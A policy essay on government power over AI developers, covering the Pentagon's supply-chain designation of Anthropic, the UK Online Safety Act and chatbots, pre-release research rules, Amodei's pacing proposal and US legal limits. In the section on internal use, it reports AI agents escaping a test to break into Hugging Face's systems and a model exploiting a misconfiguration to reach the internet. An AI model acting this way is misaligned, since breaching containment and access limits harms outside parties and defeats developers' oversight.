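### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made formal designations in early March under two procurement laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier to protect its information systems, and neither is an AI safety law. Their definitions of "supply chain risk" look similar, but the differences mattered a great deal.

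| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| The broadest act covered | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| The broadest result covered | To "degrade" how the system works | To "manipulate" how the product works |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
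| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 definition. Congress had been worried about attacks on military networks, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". The law also gave Hegseth no authority to make contractors boycott a company.

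Lin thought the evidence of risk was slim. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated three days after the public announcements, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But no one disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

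Officials' behaviour also weakened their case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". By April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos for sensitive work. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had not given it a proper hearing first. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

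A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary on a small news site, the majority held that a company can "manipulate" its product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

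On the point about deployed models, the majority replied that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic decides how to train each one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

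Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she called the government's decision "a spectacular overreach". In her dissent, Bot Mutiny reports, she argued that the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limit its meaning to deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's successor would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

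### Who had the better argument?

The Pentagon had a good reason not to rely on Claude. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work as instructed. Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the administration, but a defence official of either party might raise the same objection.

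This is mainly an argument for buying from another supplier. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used statute instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. The best defence of that choice is that not renewing a contract would have left Claude in contractors' products. But the Pentagon could have used contract requirements to deal with those products. Officials also did not record which less intrusive measures they had considered.

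The majority's reading of the 2018 law is plausible given the wording, but its reach is worrying. Every developer shapes its models through training and could build in a limit that the Pentagon dislikes. If doing this openly counts as manipulation, the law covers every developer, and the official in charge decides which of them to exclude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

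The accounts of the Pentagon's reasons in the two cases are also hard to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. In San Francisco, government lawyers wrote that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter the model regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this to mean that the company could not have avoided the designation by accepting the term.

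Government lawyers also retreated from much of what Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's briefing, they told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said that, under the 2010 designation, contractors could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system. The announcement had therefore threatened far more than the law allowed, but customers had to make decisions before the lawyers explained this.

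### Where the dispute stands

Lin had suspended the measures in March. The administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Her August ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

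The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

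A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, for the defence news site DefenseScoop). On 20 November, Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* called a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

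Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. Even if Anthropic wins, it may not get that business back.

By the three-part test, the use of the 2010 law was scope creep in purpose and subject, because Hegseth used a power meant for saboteurs against an American company that had stated its terms openly. The argument that the use of the 2018 law was scope creep is weaker while the D.C. Circuit's reading stands. The Pentagon wanted fewer safety restrictions, and neither power came from AI safety rules, so the same dispute could have arisen in a country with no AI regulation.

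New safety powers could still do harm. An official who could also refuse to license Anthropic's next model would have had one more threat to make in February. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has raised this worry in an essay on the dispute. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits.

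### Britain's Online Safety Act and chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other.

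In November 2024 Ofcom explained in an open letter how the UK's Online Safety Act applies to AI. The Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with other users on the service, if it searches several websites, or if it generates pornography. A chatbot that only answers one person from its own model could fall outside the Act.

The gap became a political problem in January 2026, after people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, where users had shared such images. It said it could not investigate xAI over illegal images made with the separate Grok service because of the way the Act treats chatbots.

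In February Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government announced that it would make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. It planned to do this through the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament, and sought to let ministers amend the Act by regulation.

The power here came from a safety mandate, which grew to cover a technology that legislators had not planned for. Ofcom acknowledged the gap in the Act instead of stretching the law to cover Grok, and left ministers to ask Parliament for more powers. The change is therefore closer to a legislated extension than to scope creep. This is less true of the power to amend the Act by regulation, which would let ministers decide much of the detail later with less scrutiny than a bill receives.

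A social network can comply with the same duty by removing an illegal post after somebody reports it, but a chatbot provider has to stop the model from producing the material in the first place, by changing its training or adding filters. A cautious company will block some lawful answers too, as Anthropic's new classifier did with harmless coding requests.

Illegal content is a much narrower category than "core socialist values", and most of it has nothing to do with politics. The offence of foreign interference, which can involve misleading people to influence an election, is probably the closest the Act comes to political speech. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer helps someone commit that offence would take judgment. Ministers can also add priority offences with Parliament's approval, which would widen the range of answers that companies must prevent.

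### Could approval carry secret demands?

Critics of licensing warn that officials who approve releases could privately ask for changes to political answers. In this scenario, a company with a finished model loses money every day it waits for approval, the talks are confidential, and no published standard limits what officials may raise. The officials ask the company to make the model "safer" on elections or on criticism of the president. The change costs little, so the company makes it without disclosing it.

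The public record of June 2026 contains no such demand. Commerce's letters and Anthropic's account concern security, and OpenAI described its limited preview in similar terms. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about "alignment" with US interests is too vague to be evidence of one. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because the August framework is unpublished and a successful secret demand would leave little trace. Researchers could compare a model's political answers before and after a review, but they could not tell from the answers alone why the company had changed them.

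Open attempts to influence political answers are easier to find. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot linked Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies to fascism, and a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March the technology ministry told platforms to get explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to the Indian public. It dropped that requirement two weeks later, after criticism. This case comes closest to the critics' warning because the government demanded prior approval within days of an answer that had offended it, though officials made both the accusation and the demand in public.

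In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump poorly among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records, citing the state's consumer protection law, which is not specific to AI.

American safety testers have already examined models' political content in one limited case. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. That September, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. This was open testing of foreign products, and buyers may well want to know the results. But CAISI now has a method for scoring a model's politics, and it also tests American models before release.

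Companies can also publicly refuse government demands. Amodei did so in February 2026, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and his refusal revealed what the Pentagon had asked for. The designation that followed may make the next company less willing to do the same.

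## Can safety rules reach research before anything is released?

Developers often use their newest models inside the company for weeks or months before anyone else can. In that time someone could steal a model, the model could do damage during a test, or staff could use it to build a stronger one. Rules that apply only at release prevent none of this, so a government that wants to prevent it has to regulate what developers do before release.

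### What would officials need to see?

A model's weights are a file, and someone who steals it can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Nobody can recall the stolen copy. The worst models to lose may be those a company has decided not to release. To check a company's defences, officials would need to see how its networks are laid out, which employees can reach the weights and how past break-in attempts went. They would also have to decide how much protection is enough. They might want a say in hiring too, since employees can steal weights and export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export.

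Security rules have some support even among people who dislike most AI regulation. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to rely on existing laws, but he finds proposals on training security the least controversial of those he reviewed and calls much of their content "basic hygiene".

Internal use can also hurt people outside the company. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Lorica describes another case in September, when an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet. To regulate such use, officials would need incident reports, records of what the agents did, and someone qualified to judge whether a test environment was secure. California's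 SB 53, a mild version of such regulation, requires reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of large developers' own assessments of internal use, but gives officials no power to examine the systems themselves.

Rules on AI that helps to build its successor would require officials to see the most of a developer's internal research. People in the field call this process recursive self-improvement, and they worry that each model will speed up work on the next until nobody can check the results in time. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. According to Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, Anthropic's researchers have found that their models significantly outperform humans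 at a task that involves speeding up model training when both have the same limited time.

To limit this, officials would have to know which model the staff used for each piece of research and what the research was for. They would then decide which projects could go ahead, which means directing research, the highest of the five degrees of influence. A rule on weight security need not go beyond testing.

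### The nuclear precedent

The US government has claimed power over unreleased research before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Restricted data is secret from the moment someone creates it until officials release it, so lawyers call it "born secret". No official has to classify it first, as they do with ordinary government information.

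The government read the Atomic Energy Act as restricting nuclear weapons information even if its creator didn't work for the government and had never seen a government document. Under that reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would hold "restricted data" and could commit a crime by showing it to someone likely to use it against the United States. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 so that private companies could build nuclear power plants, but it kept the restricted data category.

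The best-known test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, used public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants to figure out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. When an editor sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, the government sued to stop publication.

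Judge Robert Warren banned the article in March. He thought it probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but he feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether the government can own a secret that a private person worked out alone.

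By the three-part test, this was probably not scope creep, because the mandate was extremely broad from the start. Congress wrote the definition in 1946 to cover "all data" on the subject, whoever produced it, though probably few legislators were thinking about magazines.

A single leak of AI weights, like a leak of nuclear secrets, could do great and permanent harm. Losing weights is the greater danger, because a thief needs only enough chips to run the model, while a reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, a great deal of engineering and probably a government's budget.

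Secrecy from birth is a much worse fit for research ideas. Few people outside weapons programmes need to know how a hydrogen bomb works, but a more efficient way to train a neural network is useful to a hospital as well as a weapons designer. If such methods were secret from birth, a graduate student could create restricted data without realising it and break the law by presenting the work at a seminar. The government also started the nuclear field and owned nearly all the important material, whereas companies and universities built modern AI, largely on published papers. Secrecy works poorly when outsiders can work out the same idea, as Hansen's letter shows, and thousands of people are now looking for better training methods.

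Amodei's proposals of November 2026 do not include classifying research. The precedent matters mainly as a warning about how a law defines what it covers, because a law that covers knowledge rather than a particular object or act can apply to anyone who has the same idea.

### Reports on training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was the first American attempt to make AI developers report on work they had not finished. It required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing or planned to develop certain powerful models. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, report who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

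Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the duty applied above these lines:

| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second |

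A cluster that just met the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general-model threshold of 10^26 operations at full theoretical capacity. Real training uses perhaps 40% of that capacity, so the run would take about 29 days. Officials who knew where such clusters were would know who could train a covered model within about a month, even if the company had not announced a plan.

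Congress had not passed a law requiring any of this. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War that was meant to let the president make industry supply the military. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies. Critics in Congress and the technology industry objected that Biden was stretching a wartime production law to supervise civilian software, and in March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI".

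The administration had a reasonable answer, since Commerce had used the same power for decades to survey companies that supply the armed forces, and the military was going to depend on AI. That justifies asking who can build large models and whether the models are reliable enough for defence, but it is a weaker reason to collect every kind of safety result from a company that sells chatbots. The argument that this was scope creep in purpose is therefore fairly good, but companies only had to report, and nothing in the order let officials stop a training run.

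In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which would have covered training planned for the next six months. Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finished the rule.

The duty had lasted less than 15 months, so this expansion of government power was not permanent. Its short life also shows that a safety rule is fragile when it rests on a president's reading of an old law. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, and 13 months after the duty ended, Hegseth raised the possibility of using it against Anthropic. He did not need Biden's precedent, because the Act had always given the government stronger powers over production than powers to demand information.

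### "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2026 people inside the companies began to ask for rules on research. In June Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on how slowly legislation moves compared with AI. He called for mandatory testing for four risks, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). The total later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down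 alone.

Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for coordination later without changing the pace of development now. They did not ask for a slowdown or any particular law. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped the letter attract so many names.

Vagueness is harmless in a petition, but a mandate this vague would put almost no limits on an agency. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody knows what pacing means or how officials would carry it out, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. IFP, a Washington think tank, has started to fill in details by recommending that the US and China jointly develop guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them.

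### Amodei's November plan

In September Amodei went further than the employees and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he developed this into "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require or allow | Highest degree of influence |
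|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Reporting |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block releases, internal use or training | Prior approval, in effect |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with roughly an employee's access | Testing |
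| A speed limit | A much more capable new model cannot help to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days | Direction of research |
| Pacing the frontier | The government blocks training or deployment past certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match | Prior approval |

Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Under his proposal, the government could block a model only if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", and only through a "well-defined administrative process". The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The speed limit would cover only the use of models with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable.

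Other parts of the plan leave room for the rules to expand. A "qualified agency" could increase the waiting period "substantially", and Amodei gives no upper limit. If the agency raised the wait from 90 days to three years, the result would be close to the pause he rejects, yet officials could say the law had allowed it from the start. He also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under this approach, though, federal limits on the mandate would not bind the states.

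The effect of the wait depends on how often companies produce new models. If a company finishes a much stronger one every 120 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep its newest model out of capability research for half to three quarters of the time before the next one is finished. Staff could still use the previous model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

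Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment, and it allows safety and security work during the wait. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In Lifland's model, the effect of this second step is two or three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes there will be six more generations of models before an AI that nobody can stop, and calculates that waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days. Lifland and Häggström both think Amodei proposes too little, so the people most worried about AI would press a new agency to use its discretion to lengthen the wait.

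### When does a coding agent count?

Amodei argues that self-improvement is a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to speed up the mathematics on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end, a future model might build its own successor without human involvement. He says the law needs "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes". Lorica doubts that anyone has found such a way, and asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count as self-improvement.

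Suppose an engineer at a frontier company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to speed up the pipeline that feeds data to the chips while a model trains. The chips have been sitting idle because the pipeline is slow. The agent rewrites part of the code and cuts the length of a training run by 10%. The engineer reads the change and approves it.

Ten routine improvements that each shorten a training run by 10% would together cut it to about 35% of its original length (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), so a company could train almost three models in the time it once needed for one. A rule that exempted all routine engineering might therefore miss much of the acceleration it was supposed to prevent.

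| Definition of self-improvement | Does it cover the engineer's agent? | Effect on academic and open-source work |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI to build AI | Yes | Covers a student whose agent tidies up a training script |
| AI that improves the process behind further improvements | Arguably, because every later run is faster | Covers much research on training methods and many shared tools |
| A much stronger new model that makes future frontier models more capable | Only if the agent runs on such a model during the wait, and if faster training counts as greater capability | Spares small models but could delay the release of open weights |
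| AI that builds its successor without human intervention and understanding | No, because the engineer read the change | Almost none today |

Small changes to the wording or the facts can reverse these answers. Suppose the agent instead runs 200 experiments overnight and picks the settings that work best. The engineer approves them without knowing why they work, which is common in machine learning. If the law covers AI development without human intervention *and* understanding, both must be missing, so it doesn't apply here because clicking "approve" counts as intervention. Changing "and" to "or" would mean that only one has to be missing, and the law would cover a good deal of ordinary research.

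Amodei's version would not affect most university groups, because they do not train frontier models. It would be harder on a developer that wants to publish the weights of a new frontier model, since anyone could then use them for AI research. The developer might have to keep the weights private until the wait ended, in which case the research rule would also delay their release.

Shared software poses a harder problem because academic and commercial laboratories use many of the same open-source training tools. A volunteer could use a newly released model to make the same 10% improvement in one of these tools, and every frontier company could then install the update. The new model would have helped build the next generation without any frontier company breaking the rule. Officials could tolerate this gap, stop frontier companies from installing such updates, or extend the rule to the volunteers.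 An agency that extended the rule would still be pursuing its original purpose, but it would be regulating people whom legislators had meant to leave out.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. The cap would apply to human and AI work alike, so officials would not have to define self-improvement. But they would need to know what a company's chips were doing and to tell research apart from work for customers.

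### Who decides what is too risky?

Tosin Akintola of Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that Amodei never defines "unacceptable risk" and would make the government the "ultimate arbiter" of which models reach the market. Akintola finds this position strange coming from a company that had just suffered from arbitrary decisions by the same government. The objection is stronger for research than for products, because if an official blocked a training run, the company might be the only one able to dispute the decision.

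Supporters reply that AI can be dangerous inside the laboratory before any release. Lifland concedes that officials would have to make contested judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature, and he sees "many huge problems" with the power to block. He supports it anyway because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own plans. METR's work at Anthropic gives some support to this argument. As Akintola notes, METR wrote that the company had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions. A public body with its own access might not have to rely on what a company chooses to disclose.

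The proper process Amodei calls for would also address part of the complaint about June, when Commerce acted through a private letter with no hearing. But a new statute would add a power to block training, and Commerce would keep the export power it used in June unless Congress also limited it.

The case for rules before release is strongest where an inspector can check a fact, such as who can copy the weights or whether a test system is connected to the internet. It is weaker for research on self-improvement, where an official has to judge what the work is for. The NIH guidelines of 1976 also restricted experiments before anyone had a product to sell, but scientists could list the experiments they wanted to ban.

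## What legal limits stand in the way?

Courts in the US and the EU can stop a good deal of scope creep, but mainly when officials put it in writing and somebody is willing to challenge it. An American agency that barred anyone from training or releasing a frontier model without its approval would probably lose in court unless Congress had clearly given it that power. But if an official from that agency phoned a developer and asked it to wait, a judge might never hear about it.

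### Major questions and the Clean Air Act

When Congress passed the modern Clean Air Act in 1970, Americans mostly worried about smog and soot. The Act defined "air pollutant" broadly enough to cover almost anything that enters the air, and it required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate new-car emissions that endanger public health or welfare. In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate carbon dioxide from cars, partly because it thought Congress had not meant the Act to deal with climate change. Massachusetts and others sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases fit the definition.

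The Court had therefore widened a mandate that the agency wanted to keep narrow. This is a weak example of creep, because the 1970 text already counted effects on climate as harm to welfare. But the ruling also led the EPA to apply other parts of the Act, including one that required permits for plants that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those amounts are large for soot but very small for carbon dioxide. To avoid having to regulate schools and apartment blocks, the EPA raised the figure to as much as 100,000 tons on its own authority. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency cannot rewrite numbers that Congress has put in a statute. The same rule would protect a compute threshold in a federal statute.

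The best-known dispute was over the Clean Power Plan of 2015. The Clean Air Act let the EPA set standards based on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency took this to include making coal plants produce less electricity or subsidise gas, wind and solar power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected that reading 6–3 under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming power over a question of great economic or political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress.

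Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to licensing AI models, although both work at organisations concerned with dangerous AI and would like licensing to survive in court. They conclude that no existing agency has the authority to require it. CAISI, for example, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose statute lets it set standards but not penalise anyone for ignoring them. CAISI could hardly make its voluntary tests a legal condition of release without a new law.

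The doctrine is a weaker limit on reporting requirements. Mark and Scher think the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, might allow the government to require developers to disclose large training runs, but not to ban them from releasing models. The doctrine applies only to federal agencies, so it would not stop a California official from interpreting a California statute too broadly.

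### Who decides what a statute means?

In *Loper Bright* (2024), owners of herring boats objected to a rule that made them pay for the federal observers they carried. The statute was unclear about who should pay. Under a 1984 doctrine, judges would have accepted the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

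Judges can still give weight to an agency's reading if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. If a court applied this standard to Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the department would have trouble showing consistency. Besides its old opinions on cloud software, Commerce had said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, as Harvard Law Review notes. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software.

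*Loper Bright* restrains officials who reinterpret an unclear statute, however much influence they seek. It gives much less protection when Congress has explicitly given them discretion. If a law lets an official act as he or she finds "appropriate", judges mostly check that the official stayed within the limits of that authority.

The limits Congress sets on an agency's power can be very loose. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power, and it last struck down a delegation to the executive for lacking one in 1935. Opponents of broad delegation hoped the Court would enforce the requirement more strictly in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers. Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission decide how much to collect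 from phone companies. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3, because the law specified what the money was for and required the commission to raise a "sufficient" amount.

A federal law that let an office redefine "frontier model" to keep up with technology would almost certainly be valid. Opponents of that power would have to persuade Congress to leave it out of the law, as California's legislators left it out of SB 53.

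### The tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a much broader reading of an old law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports in a national emergency, and President Trump had used it to put tariffs of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

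Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergencies, and that it was telling that no president had used the Act for tariffs in half a century. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part, so the statement about emergencies is not a binding holding. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the Act's words was enough to decide the case.

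The ruling should make officials more cautious about reading new powers over AI into emergency laws. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, members of the House called the June letter "a significant new application" of export controls, and novelty now counts against the government. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that if courts extend the doctrine to AI, federal controls will have a lasting legal basis only if Congress clearly authorises them.

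However, the decision rested on the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs. The 1977 Act also expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" exports, so a president who used it to stop an American company from serving foreigners would have more support in the text than Trump had for tariffs. The main obstacle would be the Act's exemption for "informational materials", which might cover a model's answers.

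### Free speech and licensing

No Supreme Court ruling settles whether the First Amendment protects AI software. The withdrawn *Bernstein* decision on encryption code still influences the argument, and Mark and Scher use it to distinguish between the parts of a model. Training algorithms are probably protected because engineers read and discuss them, while weights probably aren't, because they are numbers that instruct a machine and nobody uses them to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, but not to give the model rights of its own. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

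If the First Amendment does apply, a licence is a prior restraint, but courts still allow some licensing. In a 1965 case about Maryland's film censors, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, access to a judge and that the government bear the burden of proof. Later rulings also required clear standards. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing law for AI could meet these conditions.

The June letter would have met none of these requirements. It gave no standards or deadline and left Anthropic to apply for permission. The government would answer that it was controlling Fable's potential effects on computers, not speech, and courts allow more regulation of software on that ground. Courts have also been receptive to national security arguments. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without asking whether the groups planned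 an imminent attack on the US.

Courts might well uphold a rule against instructions for making biological weapons, even under the strictest review. They would almost certainly strike down a rule requiring models to describe the president more favourably, because the government may not favour one viewpoint over another. Free speech protection is therefore most useful against the highest degree of government influence, where the state directs content or research.

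The First Amendment also makes it hard for the government to keep AI research secret. Mark and Scher argue that forbidding scientists to publish AI research would be a "classic" prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a standard from Justice Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks, even existential ones, would meet that standard. They advise legislators to avoid blanket bans and cover only dangers that could meet it.

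The Constitution's guarantee of due process would also require officials to give notice and hold a hearing before revoking a licence. An exception for emergencies goes back at least to 1908, when the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food before holding a hearing. Officials who think a model is about to cause a disaster would invoke this exception.

### How long does a formal rule take?

Before a federal agency can issue an important rule, the White House budget office may take 90 days to review the draft. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may take another 90 to review the final version. That is 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. If the agency wants to send companies a standard set of questions, the steps Mark and Scher list add 208 days before the budget office begins its final review.

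Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI regulators from these procedures, because developers could release new models before a rule about the old ones was ready. They are right about the delay, but the procedures also alert outsiders when an agency is trying to widen its powers, and they produce written reasons that judges can examine. The Commerce Department already has a similar exemption for export controls, and the June letter gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes.

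### Export controls and judicial review

Under the U.S. Code, most of the law on administrative procedure does not apply to what the Commerce Department does under the 2018 export control statute. The exemption covers sections 553 to 559, which contain the rules on public comment and formal hearings. It also covers sections 701 to 706, which let people challenge an agency in court and require judges to set aside arbitrary decisions. The two exceptions are for penalty proceedings.

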